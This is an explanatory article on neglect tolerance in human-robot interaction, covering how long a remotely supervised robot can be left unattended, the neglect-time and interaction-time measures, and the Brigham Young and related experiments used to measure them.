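# Neglect tolerance: measuring how long an autonomous system can be left unattended

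## What is neglect tolerance?

In human-robot interaction research, neglect tolerance is a measure of how well a robot keeps up its performance while its human supervisor attends to something else. Computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed it in the early 2000s while looking for ways to let one person run several robots. Other researchers have since used it as a general measure of a robot's autonomy.

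Suppose a rescuer sends a robot into a collapsed building and also has to search its camera pictures for survivors. The robot resembles the example that Olsen and Goodrich use to explain neglect tolerance in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. It accepts a compass direction and a distance, drives until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, and then stops and waits. If the next stretch of corridor is 20 metres long and the robot covers half a metre a second, the rescuer should have 40 seconds to study the pictures. But the robot may drift left and catch on a fallen beam after 15 seconds, or an odometer error may make it stop short of the doorway. A rescuer who checks the robot every five seconds gets very little searching done, while one who checks after two minutes finds that it has stood still for at least 80 seconds. When the rescuer should check depends on the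 robot, the building and how much lost progress the rescuer will accept.

Remote robots differ in how much of the driving they leave to the operator. In teleoperation, the operator steers continuously, usually with a joystick and a video feed. In waypoint control, the operator marks points on a map and the robot finds its own way from one to the next. Supervisory control is a broader category in which a person sets goals and sometimes intervenes, while the machine carries out the actions. In shared control, the robot combines the operator's steering with its own sensor readings, for instance to keep clear of walls.

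Teleoperation is the easiest of these to build, but it takes up nearly all of a person's attention. For that reason, Crandall (2003), in *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems*, rules it out for many applications. Operators in search work have little attention to spare even without a second task. Burke (2004), in *Moonlight in Miami*, studied five robot operators in a disaster-response training exercise and found that they asked teammates for help because they had trouble keeping track of the robot's situation. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team rather than one person.

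This is why the Brigham Young group valued autonomy for the attention it frees. Olsen and Goodrich describe robots that need no human intervention as "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal". They want a robot that does what its user wants and leaves the user time for other things.

### The 2001 study

Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues were building a system that let one person at a laptop direct two small robots and switch each between several degrees of independence, which is usually called adjustable autonomy (*Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, 2001). To think about what happens to one robot when the operator turns to the other, they drew a "neglect graph". It plotted a robot's effectiveness against neglect, which is roughly the time since the operator last attended to it.

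They compared four control modes on this graph. Under full autonomy, the robot wandered and mapped its surroundings without human input. It could do this for a long time, but it gave the operator only a local map. Goal-biased autonomy let the operator drag a goal or threat icon onto the map. The icon added one vote to the procedure that chose the robot's direction, rather than steering the robot directly. The operator could get more specific tasks done this way, but a robot that had reached its goal stopped wandering and therefore stopped mapping.

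In waypoint mode, the operator laid out points and directional arrows, and the robot did well until it ran out of points. In the remaining mode, intelligent teleoperation, the operator used a joystick to suggest a direction, which the robot weighed against the obstacles it sensed. The operator could drive it into something only by pushing the joystick for long enough. This mode had the highest potential effectiveness of the four but almost no neglect tolerance.

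Robots under more operator control therefore tended to work better when attended, but their performance fell faster when they were neglected. Goodrich and colleagues offer this as a rule of thumb, and it is best read as a description of the robots of the time. When Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) redrew the graph in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, they still gave the fully autonomous robot less potential, but only "given the current state of the art". The concept allows a robot to be both very effective and very tolerant of neglect, and the stated aim of the 2001 design work was to move robots in that direction.

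The 2001 curves showed what the designers expected and were not based on data. The experiment to check them was still being planned, and would have people drive the robot around the top floor of the group's building while counting down from 3653 in sevens. Crandall's thesis reports a version in which four drivers solved two-digit arithmetic problems instead. When the robot helped with the steering, the drivers spent an average of 57% of their time on arithmetic, against 38% with plain joystick control, and finished the course faster. Four people on one course is thin evidence for a general measure, but all four did better on both counts with the steering help.

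The group could also borrow from existing engineering, because operators of distant robots had long had to cope with communication delay. Crandall and Goodrich, in a follow-up also titled *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, put the round trip for a signal at around 45 minutes to Mars, 5 seconds to the Moon, and half a second between their own laptop and robot. An operator who turns from robot A to robot B delays the exchange with robot A, much as a long radio link would, though by choice. Control methods designed for a given length of delay should therefore suit a similar length of neglect. Olsen and Goodrich accordingly credit earlier work on slow communication links with much of what designers knew about neglect-tolerant robots.

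The analogy is imperfect. Someone waiting for a signal from Mars can spend the wait thinking about the rover, but someone returning from work with another robot needs time to work out where the first robot is and what it is doing. Crandall's 2003 thesis and the 2005 paper both account for this effect of switching. The robot's performance may keep falling while the person catches up, so the person has to turn back to it some time before its performance becomes unacceptable.

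### Neglect time, interaction time and the threshold

The 2005 paper turned the sketch into a set of definitions. Crandall and colleagues treat the robot's autonomy and the operator's interface as a single design, which they call an interaction scheme, because changing either one can alter how long a person can look away or how long it takes to correct the robot afterwards. Crandall's four drivers used the same joystick and display throughout. Only the robot's share of the steering changed, and the time they could spare for arithmetic changed with it. A clearer display might also have freed some time, without any change to the robot.

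The performance threshold is the lowest performance the supervisor will accept. For a robot finding its way through a maze, Crandall and colleagues measure performance as the rate at which the robot closes the distance to its goal, divided by the best rate it could achieve. A robot moving at full speed along the shortest route scores 1, a stationary one scores 0, and one driving away from its goal scores below 0.

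Neglect time (NT) is the expected time for which a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below the threshold. In symbols, let P(t) be the expected performance t seconds after the person turns away, and let θ be the threshold. For a robot whose performance declines steadily, NT is the time at which

P(NT) = θ.

A lower θ gives a longer NT, so a robot's NT is undefined until someone decides what level of performance is acceptable. P(t) is the expected performance, averaged over many runs, so a robot with an NT of 40 seconds may well get stuck after 15 seconds in one corridor and run for a minute in the next.

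Interaction time (IT) is the expected time a person must spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance. For the rescuer, this covers finding the robot on the map, seeing what stopped it, choosing a new direction and entering it. Olsen and Goodrich argue that in most cases the mental work outweighs physical work such as typing in the direction.

### Three uses of one term

Authors have used "neglect tolerance" to mean three different things. In Crandall's thesis, and in Crandall and Goodrich, *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, it means the whole curve of decline, P(t). Elsewhere it means a single time, the NT just defined. Olsen and Goodrich use both senses within a page, first introducing neglect tolerance as a measure of how effectiveness declines and then defining it as the time that passes before effectiveness falls too low. In 2005, Crandall and colleagues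 settled on the pair (NT, IT), reasoning that a person with several tasks needs to know both numbers.

The definition that spread treats neglect tolerance as a single length of time. In 2006 Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, in *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, proposed neglect tolerance as a general measure of robot autonomy and described it as the time before performance drops below an acceptable level. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) still uses that definition.

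The choice of measure matters in practice. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It might reason its way through a long job unattended, which gives it an excellent NT, yet writing the orders could take so long that the user ends up with less free time than before. They see the same problem in robots that run by themselves for a while and then go back to their engineers for reprogramming, since that work is interaction too. These robots look very good if only NT is measured, but measuring IT as well shows how much of people's time they take. A curve of performance over time unattended can also show that the better robot depends on the threshold, because one robot may hold a high level of performance for longer while the other holds a modest level for longer. It is safest to use "neglect tolerance" for the general property and NT or IT for a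 number.

The idea behind neglect tolerance is older than the name. Crandall and colleagues at Brigham Young acknowledge that psychologists had already plotted performance on a task against the mental resources a person gives it, and against performance on a second task that competes for the same attention. Crandall's group added a plot of the robot's performance against the time since its operator looked away.

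### Autonomy levels, reliability and trust

Neglect tolerance is close to some definitions of autonomy, but it differs from a *level* of autonomy. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant definition of autonomy in the field is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision. *Live Document*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, gives the time a robot can be neglected as one working definition. The best-known scale of levels, from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, has ten steps that describe who decides but don't measure how long the system can be left unattended. At the bottom the computer offers no help, in the middle it acts if the human approves or fails to veto in time, and at the top it acts without regard to the human.

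At half speed, the rescue robot takes 80 seconds instead of 40 to travel the 20-metre corridor. Its neglect time doubles, provided the rescuer's threshold allows the slower pace, but its level of autonomy stays the same. Olsen and Goodrich warn against pursuing neglect time alone, and give slowing a robot down as an example. Slowing down is a poor choice for a robot that has to reach a target, but it might be a good one for a robot that has to examine the rocks and trees along its route.

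Neglect tolerance differs from mean time between failures, which reliability engineers use to measure the average running time between breakdowns. A robot that has reached the end of its corridor and is waiting for orders has not broken down. It could run for hundreds of hours between breakdowns and still need a person every 40 seconds. Waiting and a jammed wheel both count as lost performance in measuring neglect time, so the figure alone doesn't show what went wrong. Steinfeld and colleagues recommend neglect tolerance for an overall picture of a robot's autonomy, but warn that it gives no details such as failure modes. For navigation, they also suggest counting an operator's unplanned interventions per unit of time, which is closer to a reliability figure.

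Trust is a property of the person, but it can affect measurements of the robot's neglect tolerance. A nervous rescuer may check the robot every 10 seconds even though it could have run unattended for 40. An experimenter can exclude the rescuer's nervousness by placing the robot at random spots, giving it goals and timing how long it keeps making progress. If the experimenter instead times the gaps between instructions, the robot appears to tolerate only 10 seconds of neglect, partly because the rescuer is nervous.

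## What happens to a robot's performance when nobody attends to it?

On a single trip, a simple robot usually works at full speed until something stops it. The smooth decline on a neglect graph appears only when someone averages many trips. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a compass-following robot that has to cross a field of trees and rocks from one corner to a target in the opposite corner. The user plans a path of three straight segments and gives the robot a direction and a distance for the first. If performance means progress along the segment, the robot scores 1 while it drives and 0 once it has stopped.

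The stopping point varies from trip to trip, and Olsen and Goodrich assume that the distance to an obstacle follows a normal distribution. Suppose the stopping times average 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. Of 100 robots sent out, about 98 are still moving after 20 seconds, 84 after 30, 50 after 40 and 16 after 50. Each moving robot scores 1 and each stopped robot scores 0, so the average score is simply the share still moving:

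P(t) = Pr(T > t),

where T is the time at which a robot stops. The curve slopes gently even though no robot ever slows down.

For this robot, choosing a threshold on expected performance means choosing an acceptable chance that it has stopped. With θ at 0.5, the neglect time is 40 seconds, and by then half the robots are standing still, rather than each robot having slowed to half speed. A supervisor who wants 84% of robots still moving has to come back after 30 seconds.

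### Obstacles and world complexity

Olsen and Goodrich point out that the curve would be the same in a larger field with thousands of trees and rocks, as long as the number per square metre didn't change. Changing the density changes the curve because it changes how far the robot gets before it reaches an obstacle.

A different assumption about the obstacles gives a simple formula. Suppose they lie entirely at random, with ρ of them per square metre, and that any obstacle centred within a strip w metres wide along the robot's path will stop it. A robot moving at v metres a second sweeps wv square metres each second, and the chance that it is still moving after t seconds is

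P(t) = e^(−ρwvt).

This curve falls fastest at the start, whereas the one for normally distributed distances stays nearly flat at first. Setting P(NT) = θ gives

NT = ln(1/θ) / (ρwv).

With one obstacle per 40 square metres, a strip one metre wide, a speed of half a metre a second and a threshold of 0.5, neglect tolerance is about 55 seconds. Doubling the number of obstacles cuts it to 28 seconds.

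Inside a building, junctions cause trouble as well as obstacles. The Brigham Young group therefore combined the two into a score for world complexity, which runs from 0 to 1. Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, calculate it as

C = w_c C_c + w_b C_b,

where C_c measures clutter, C_b measures branching, and w_c and w_b are weights. Branching is the average number of directions open to the robot as it travels. Clutter comes from how sharply the robot's sonar readings, heading and speed fluctuate. Crandall and Goodrich give two simulated mazes as examples, one scoring 0.373 and the other, visibly simpler, 0.216.

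The complexity score is flawed because it depends partly on how the robot moves. A robot that moves erratically in an empty corridor because of a faulty sensor would make the corridor score as cluttered. Goodrich and colleagues accept rough estimates because, they argue, complexity can be defined as whatever in the environment makes performance decline. But that definition partly builds in the finding that performance declines with complexity. Crandall also found that performance sometimes rose slightly with complexity in the middle of the range, and that the expected pattern was clearer when clutter was plotted alone. Clutter and branching evidently affect robots differently, and combining them in a single number obscures the difference.

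### A model with two functions

Crandall and colleagues describe the robot's performance with one function for the time when nobody attends to it and another for the time when somebody does. In the notation of Crandall's thesis, performance p is

p = V_N(π; t_off, c) while the operator neglects the robot, and

p = V_S(π; t_on, c, t_N) while the operator serves it.

Here π is the interaction scheme, c is the complexity of the world, t_off is the time since the operator turned away, t_on is the time since the operator turned back, and t_N is the length of the neglect just before that. V_N and V_S are random processes, so each describes a spread of possible performances at each moment. Plotting the average of V_N against time gives the neglect impact curve, which is the P(t) of the examples above, and plotting the average of V_S gives the interface efficiency curve.

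V_S includes t_N because a robot neglected for a minute may need more help than one neglected for ten seconds. V_N has no term for earlier neglect because Crandall assumes that every visit restores the robot's expected performance to its peak. The assumption suited the experiments, in which most operators could stay with a robot as long as they liked. Goodrich and colleagues warn that the resulting curve may be inaccurate for a robot that has had too little attention. This limitation matters because an overloaded operator is likely to cut visits short.

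### One cycle of attention

The rescuer's search of the collapsed building illustrates the full cycle. The robot stands just inside the entrance, and its performance stays at 0 for the first few seconds while the rescuer studies the map and the video. Once the rescuer enters a direction, the robot sets off and its performance climbs along the interface efficiency curve to a peak.

The rescuer then turns to the camera pictures, and the robot's expected performance starts to fall along the neglect impact curve. The rescuer turns back before performance reaches the threshold. It keeps falling for a few more seconds while the rescuer catches up, a delay known as the switching cost. When the new instruction takes effect, performance climbs again, this time from above 0.

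Switching back to the robot takes up some of the rescuer's free time. If expected performance would cross the threshold after 40 seconds and the rescuer needs five seconds to catch up, the rescuer has only 35 seconds for the pictures. Crandall and colleagues describe neglect time as lasting until the operator has turned back and performance is climbing again, so by their description the five seconds count as neglect even though the rescuer is already busy with the robot.

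If the robot's performance would fall below the threshold in under five seconds, the rescuer can't leave it unattended at all. Crandall found such a case in the more complex simulated mazes, with a robot that took one instruction per intersection. Its performance dropped so soon that no period of neglect was acceptable once Crandall allowed for switching time.

Crandall and colleagues note that a person's intervention can also make a robot perform worse, in which case the model's interface efficiency curve goes down.

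### What the threshold decides

The choice of performance threshold determines the neglect time, the interaction time and the robot's average performance. Suppose a robot's performance peaks at 0.8, falls by 0.01 per second during neglect and rises by 0.04 per second once new instructions take effect. Each time the operator returns, they need four seconds to catch up, during which performance keeps falling.

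| Threshold | NT (seconds) | IT (seconds) | Share of operator's time | Average performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 19 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 14 | 28% | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 9 | 36% | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 6.5 | 52% | 0.75 |

NT and IT both include the four seconds of catching up, so the shares include them only once. At a threshold of 0.4, for instance, the cycle lasts 50 seconds, and the operator spends 14 of those seconds on the robot.

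The higher the performance threshold, the more operator time each further gain in performance takes. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 takes another 8% of the operator's time and adds 0.1 to average performance. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 takes a further 16% and adds only 0.05. In this example, the whole increase comes from the time the operator needs to catch up at each visit. An operator who could catch up instantly would spend 20% of the time on the robot at any of these thresholds, because more frequent visits would be proportionally shorter.

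Measured curves are less regular than these straight lines, but they also show diminishing returns. For the robot that took one instruction per intersection, in a fairly simple maze, Crandall calculated that average performance rose until the robot took up about half of the operator's time, then fell. Reducing that share to 30% lowered performance only slightly. Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance*, found a similar "sweetspot" for two kinds of robot in an exploration task. Both results were calculated from measured curves; the experimenters did not test operators at each of these rates.

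Sometimes the operator cannot choose the threshold. If the rescuer must spend 30 seconds on each camera picture, that determines how long the robot is neglected, and therefore its average performance. Either way, the average over one cycle holds for the whole job only if the surroundings stay much the same. When a robot moves from an open hall into a passage full of rubble, its performance follows a different curve, and its old neglect time no longer applies.

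### Three kinds of robot compared

Later experiments with student operators and simulated robots put numbers on some of the curves that the group had sketched in 2001.

The teleoperated robot's performance fell most steeply. Goodrich and colleagues report that it reached zero after about half a second of neglect, because the robot stopped when operators let go of the joystick to use the mouse. Crandall and Goodrich report that operators also brought this robot back to its peak performance about ten seconds sooner than robots under the other two schemes. A teleoperated robot can therefore have an excellent interface efficiency curve but almost no neglect time.

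The performance of the robot that took one instruction per intersection (point-to-point control) depended heavily on how complex its surroundings were. Crandall found that at a complexity of 0.2, its expected performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 in 30 seconds. At a complexity of 0.6, it started at about 0.42 and was close to zero within about 12 seconds. Once the robot had used up its instruction, it wandered instead of standing still as the teleoperated robot did, and its movements towards and away from the goal cancelled out on average. An expected performance of zero can therefore mean either that a robot is waiting safely or that it is roaming, and the difference may matter a great deal to a supervisor.

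A waypoint-following robot lasted longer because the operator could queue a series of points. At a complexity of 0.35, it was still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds, when the other two had fallen to zero or close to it. After a minute, its expected performance was still above zero at the complexity levels Crandall compared. The operator placed the waypoints on a complete map of the maze, an advantage a rescue robot might lack.

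The group did not measure a fully autonomous robot in these experiments. The curve for such a robot is only a sketch, drawn as a flat line, usually at a modest height. With a flat line, neglect time is either unlimited or zero. A robot that always performs at 0.3 can be left unattended indefinitely if the threshold is 0.2, but it never meets a threshold of 0.4. Crandall adds that no robot is completely autonomous, so the flat line is an idealisation.

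### When neglect improves performance

The waypoint robot's performance rose for a few seconds after the operator left. The robot had to turn on the spot to face its next waypoint before it could make progress, and operators often left while it was still turning. This is a small exception to the assumption that a robot performs best at the moment the operator leaves.

In a robot swarm the improvement can last much longer. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 people guide 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. An operator broadcast a heading, which each robot misread by a random amount. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with their neighbours' until they moved in roughly the same direction. A new heading brought back the errors, so an operator who kept adjusting the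 swarm never let it settle. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone "neglect benevolence".

The evidence is mixed. One condition delayed signals by ten seconds in each direction. Operators then gave about 18 heading commands on average, compared with 28 without the delay, and the swarm held together better. But the operators found fewer targets, about 17 compared with 20. The delay forced operators to wait and also gave them an out-of-date picture, so the experiment can't show how much waiting alone would have helped. When the display predicted where the robots would be, operators found about 19 targets, not significantly different from the result without delay.

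A later paper, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, defines neglect benevolence formally and raises the question of how to calculate the best time to wait. Neglect time gives only the latest acceptable moment for an operator to return, but the operator of such a system also needs to know the earliest useful moment.

### When a longer neglect time misleads

In the formula for randomly placed obstacles, halving the robot's speed increases its neglect tolerance as much as removing half the obstacles, but the slower robot travels no farther before it stops.

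A robot's performance score depends on what the experimenter compares the robot with. Crandall allows the experimenter to measure it against its own capacity for work or that of something else. A robot limited to half its former speed still scores 1 against its new top speed, but it scores at most 0.5 against its old one and so fails any higher threshold from the start. A fair comparison of fast and slow robots has to measure both against the same capacity.

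Long instructions can also cancel the benefit of a long neglect time. If a robot needs five seconds of instruction for every 40 seconds it runs alone, its user is free 89% of the time. A second robot that runs alone for ten minutes has 15 times the neglect time, but if each set of instructions takes five minutes to write, its user is free only 67% of the time. These percentages don't measure how long each free period lasts, so the second robot might still suit someone who needs ten minutes without interruption.

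A robot that makes fast progress in the wrong direction is the hardest problem to correct. Olsen and Goodrich distinguish current effectiveness, such as how fast the robot is closing on its target, from overall effectiveness, such as how long the whole trip takes. A robot that drives ten metres into a dead end at half a metre a second may reduce its straight-line distance to the target for all 20 seconds, and so perform well on current effectiveness throughout. It then needs another 20 seconds to back out, so it has gained nothing in 40 seconds, and leaving it alone for longer only delays someone noticing the problem.

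Crandall and colleagues avoided this error in their maze experiments by measuring distance along the shortest open route to the goal. By this measure, a robot that turned into a dead end was moving away from the goal, so its score immediately went negative. Calculating the route required a complete map, which they had because they built the maze. A rescuer in a collapsed building has no such map and may learn that a corridor is blocked only when the robot reaches its end.

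## How is neglect tolerance measured?

Measuring neglect time requires deciding what ends the neglect. The simplest method is to start the robot, leave it unattended, and time it until it stops. Another is to watch people work with robots and time each robot from one instruction until it stops or receives the next. The experimenter can also control when the user looks away by giving them other work for a fixed period and recording what the robot does in the meantime. These methods can give quite different figures for the same robot, mainly because the user's role differs.

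### Placing a robot at random

Olsen and Goodrich describe random placement, a method that measures neglect tolerance without a user. The experimenter averages the robot's running times over many random starting points and goals, so the result depends only on the robot and the difficulty of the world. The measurement is also easy to obtain, since a computer can run a simulated robot thousands of times.

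Random placement assumes that users would give the robot goals like the random ones and leave it alone until it stopped. When Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, applied the method to simulated search robots, the measured neglect times were consistently longer than those in actual use. Videotapes showed that users turned robots away from dead ends before the robots got stuck, and often set closer goals than they could have handled. Olsen and Wood also had no good measure of how much of a robot's running time overlapped with the user's attention. If a robot runs for 30 seconds and the user watches it for the first 10, the user has neglected it for only 20 seconds, but random placement counts all 30.

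Random placement therefore overestimates how much free time a user will have. It may still be the better way to find out what a robot would do if its user had to leave the room, because the user could not then step in early, as users tend to do. The random goals would have to resemble the ones users set.

### Timing a robot in use

Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time (AT), which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or the user gives it another command. They relate it to neglect time and interaction time by

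AT = O × IT + NT,

where O is the share of the interaction time during which the robot is active. Suppose a user spends ten seconds with a robot, which is moving for half of that time, and then leaves it to run alone for 35 seconds. Its activity time is 0.5 × 10 + 35, or 40 seconds. A car moves almost all the time that its driver is steering and tolerates almost no neglect, so its activity time is little more than its interaction time. A factory robot stands still while engineers set it up and may then run for months, so nearly all of its activity time is neglect time.

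Logging activity time is easy if software can tell whether a robot is making progress. In Olsen and Wood's simulation, a robot moved only when it was getting closer to its goal, so any moving robot was active. A more intelligent robot may have to back away from its goal to avoid an obstacle or a threat, and Olsen and Wood concede that it isn't always possible to tell when such a robot is stuck.

Olsen and Wood measured three types of robot in simulated mazes. The simple type drove straight at its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing type deflected off obstacles as long as it could still get closer to the goal. The planning type worked out a route through the area within its sensor range. Eight people at a time raced to find ten targets, and each person could use 18 robots. They offered cash prizes because some of their earlier, paid participants had made little effort, which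 distorted the results. The average activity times, presumably in seconds, were as follows.

| Robot | Obstacle density 35% | Obstacle density 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bouncing | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Planning | 14.4 | 24.2 |

More intelligent robots ran longer, and all three types ran longer when there were fewer obstacles. But when obstacle density fell from 35% to 22%, the simple robot's activity time rose by only 14%. A robot that drives straight until it hits something should run about 59% longer on average, and the simple robot fits that description best. Users probably gave it short, clear stretches to drive, so its runs usually ended at the goal or with a new command rather than at an obstacle. If so, its activity time largely reflects how far ahead users chose to plan.

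A new command also hides how long the robot would have kept going. If a user redirects a robot after 15 seconds, we know only that it could run for at least 15 seconds. Statisticians call such an observation censored and have standard ways to correct for it, but the usual corrections assume that the interruption was unrelated to how soon the robot would have failed, which is false when a user steps in because they see a dead end ahead.

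### Forcing the user to look away

An experimenter can give the user a second task to measure how much time the robot leaves free. When Crandall had four people drive a robot in a real building, they called up a new arithmetic problem whenever they felt able to. This showed what share of their time they could spare, but it could not produce a neglect curve, which requires measuring the robot's performance after many different periods of neglect, including periods that no sensible user would choose. For the later experiments, Crandall therefore had a computer decide how long each robot went without attention.

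The method also needs a score for the robot at every moment, rather than one score for the whole trip. For the maze task, Crandall and colleagues calculate their ratio of actual to best possible progress over short intervals:

performance = (d₀ − d₁) / (30 × Δt).

Here Δt is the interval's length in seconds, and d₀ and d₁ are the robot's distances from its goal, in inches, at the start and end of the interval. The simulated robot's top speed was 30 inches a second, so in half a second it could cover 15 inches. If its remaining route shrinks from 400 inches to 391 in that time, it scores 9/15, or 0.6. If the route grows to 406 inches, it scores −6/15, or −0.4. A robot that cuts a corner can briefly gain more than the formula allows, so Crandall and colleagues cap the scores at 1 and −1.

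The formula doesn't account for clutter, so a robot loses points for a detour around a box even if it steers perfectly. Scores near 1 are therefore rare even when a robot has its operator's full attention. The expected performance of a robot teleoperated by joystick peaked between 0.5 and 0.6 at a world complexity of 0.2, and at about 0.4 at a complexity of 0.7. A neglected robot that still scores 0.4 is therefore performing better than it would seem to if 1 were the benchmark.

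Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that some tasks don't allow continuous scoring. A robot looking for survivors may find nothing for ten minutes and then find two people in one room. Scoring each half-second would be a very poor measure of how well the robot was searching.

### The simulation study

The largest of these experiments appears in Crandall's thesis, in a shorter paper by Crandall and Goodrich, and again in the 2005 paper. The three accounts describe the same 40 people, so their agreement doesn't count as replication.

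The participants were undergraduate volunteers in computer science and engineering who had never driven the robots. Each completed three ten-minute sessions and used two of the three interaction schemes. Of the 120 sessions, 15 used teleoperation, 48 used point-to-point control, and 57 used waypoint control, which Crandall calls scripted control. An experimenter read the instructions from a prepared script, and participants trained on each scheme until they felt ready. They then worked in mazes chosen at random from a set of 20, and nobody saw the same maze twice.

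In each session a participant guided two simulated robots, each with its own goal. Under point-to-point and scripted control, the participant could work with a robot for as long as they liked before clicking a button marked "Done". The computer then chose a random neglect time and kept the participant from returning to that robot until the time was up. If the other robot was due for attention, the participant turned to it. Otherwise they answered two-digit addition and subtraction problems, which replaced the robot's camera and sensor display on the screen. Guiding a second robot served as a secondary task and doubled the data from each session.

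Crandall used different ranges of neglect times for different schemes so that the longest times would bring each robot's expected performance close to zero. The ranges were 5 to 30 seconds for point-to-point control and 10 to 60 seconds for scripted control. A teleoperated robot stopped as soon as its driver let go, so participants had little reason to leave it. In teleoperation sessions, the computer ended participants' control of the robot after about ten seconds, gave them one arithmetic problem, and then gave them control of one of the two robots at random.

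Two details of the set-up weaken the control over neglect. If a robot's neglect time ran out while the participant was busy with the other robot, it had to wait longer, so the assigned times were minimums. The map showing both robots also stayed on the screen during the arithmetic, so participants could glance at a neglected robot, though they couldn't instruct it. This would not have changed how the robot performed alone, but it may have helped participants catch up more quickly when they returned.

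This study produced the neglect curves compared earlier, in which only the scripted robot was still doing much useful work after 30 seconds. Crandall and colleagues also calculated how much attention each robot would need to maintain an average performance of about 0.3. The teleoperated robot needed attention almost constantly, and the point-to-point robot needed far more than the scripted one.

The length of neglect had less effect on recovery than one might expect. For the point-to-point robot at a complexity of 0.35, the recovery curves after 10, 20 and 30 seconds of neglect were almost the same from about the fifth second on. Crandall infers that participants relied on the display to see what was happening, rather than on their memory of the robot.

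Under scripted control, visits took about as long after 20 seconds of neglect as after 40, but much longer after 60 seconds in all except the simplest mazes. Many of the visits after the shorter periods were brief checks on a robot that was still working through its waypoints. After a minute, the robot had more often reached its goal and needed a new list. An interaction time measured after short periods of neglect would therefore be too low for a supervisor who plans to stay away longer. To avoid this, Crandall and colleagues define interaction time as the average length of visits that followed a neglect of length NT.

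The curves are less reliable for the most complex mazes. Crandall sorted the data into half-second steps and into complexity bands 0.05 wide. For point-to-point control after 30 seconds of neglect, the band at 0.35 held 27 samples, but each band from 0.8 upwards held four or fewer. Some bands held none, and Crandall filled these gaps by interpolating and smoothing across neighbouring bands.

### From the simulator to a real building

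Crandall says he used a simulator because the design required 20 mazes that were always ready for use, and because real robots wear out and can break down during an experiment. In the thesis, he claims only that the simulator reproduces real-world trends, and he warns against using its curves for real robots.

To check the trends, Crandall repeated the driving test with seven people in a simulated copy of the building. Steering help again freed some of the drivers' time. Drivers with plain joystick control spent 64% of their time on arithmetic in the simulator, compared with 38% in the real building. With steering help they spent 72%, compared with 57%. The simulated robot had no noise in its sensors or movements, and the real one had longer network delays. The groups were small and consisted of different people, but the simulator seems to give the right order for the two schemes and too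 high a figure for the time each leaves free.

Crandall and colleagues then tried their method on a real robot. They put a Pioneer II, a wheeled research robot with a camera, sonar and a laser range-finder, in a condemned building, and added boxes to make the rooms more like a maze. They used two layouts, one simple and one more complex. Eight college students guided the robot under point-to-point and scripted control, with the computer game Tetris as the secondary task.

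In the simulator, scripted control was better than point-to-point control in almost every respect. In the building, the point-to-point robot reached higher performance when attended, but its performance fell much faster when it was neglected. Scripted control still needed less of the user's time, so a designer would have to choose between saving that time and getting higher performance.

Crandall and colleagues trace the change largely to localisation, the robot's estimate of its own position. The simulated robot always had its exact position, but the Pioneer's estimate could be wrong, so it sometimes misplaced the waypoints that users had put on the map. If a user marked the middle of a doorway, for example, the robot might head for the wall beside it. An instruction to turn left at the next opening is less vulnerable to this error, because the robot can look for the opening with its sensors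 without needing its map position. Poor localisation lowered the scripted robot's performance even when somebody was attending to it.

This explanation is plausible, but other differences between the two groups could also account for the result. The eight students had driven the robot before with a similar interface, whereas the 40 people in the simulator were novices. The eight also played Tetris instead of doing arithmetic and had no second robot to look after. It is safer to conclude that a simulator's ranking of interaction schemes may not hold on a real robot, particularly if one scheme depends on information that the simulator supplies perfectly.

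### When neglect could destroy the robot

In *Reduction of User Interaction by Autonomy*, Morfopoulos, McHenry and Matthies decided against measuring neglect tolerance because they judged the risk of damage from unseen obstacles and moving traffic too high for the user to stop watching the robot's camera pictures. They worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory with a Packbot, a small tracked robot, which they drove through streets and up stairs. A robot that drives off a kerb or into traffic could be lost altogether, whereas stopping in a maze loses it time.

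In one experiment, researchers recorded every mouse click and drag while an experienced user completed eight runs with a robot. Four runs were on an easy course of paved roads, about 270 metres long, and four were on a harder course of about 160 metres with grass, kerbs and two flights of stairs. On each course, the user teleoperated the robot in two runs and used its autonomous behaviours where possible in the other two. Autonomy reduced the share of time the user spent operating the controls from about 96% to 28% on the easy course, and from 80% to 48% on the hard one.

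Despite these figures, the user gained no free time. Morfopoulos and colleagues report that the user watched the screen throughout every run and could not have done anything else. The robot's obstacle detection missed drops such as kerbs and the edges of planters, and could not tell that a car was moving. At one point the user had to cancel a waypoint to keep the robot away from a planter. The autonomous stretches lasted between 10 and 19 seconds on average, but counting them as neglect times would overstate how long the robot could be left unattended.

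The 2005 performance score would not have revealed the danger either, because it is 0 both for a robot waiting safely for orders and for one lying upside down in a planter. A team testing neglect on a real street could post an observer with an emergency stop and treat each use of it as the end of the neglect. The measured neglect tolerance would then depend partly on how cautious the observer was.

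### Measuring with fewer people

Crandall and Goodrich admit that studies like theirs take a great deal of time and are sometimes impractical. To see how much the curves would change with far less data, Crandall drew 15 of the 120 sessions at random, with three participants for each scheme. Heavier smoothing made up for some of the missing samples. The average curves usually stayed within 0.2 of the originals, and a second random draw gave similar results. Both draws put the schemes in much the same order as the full study.

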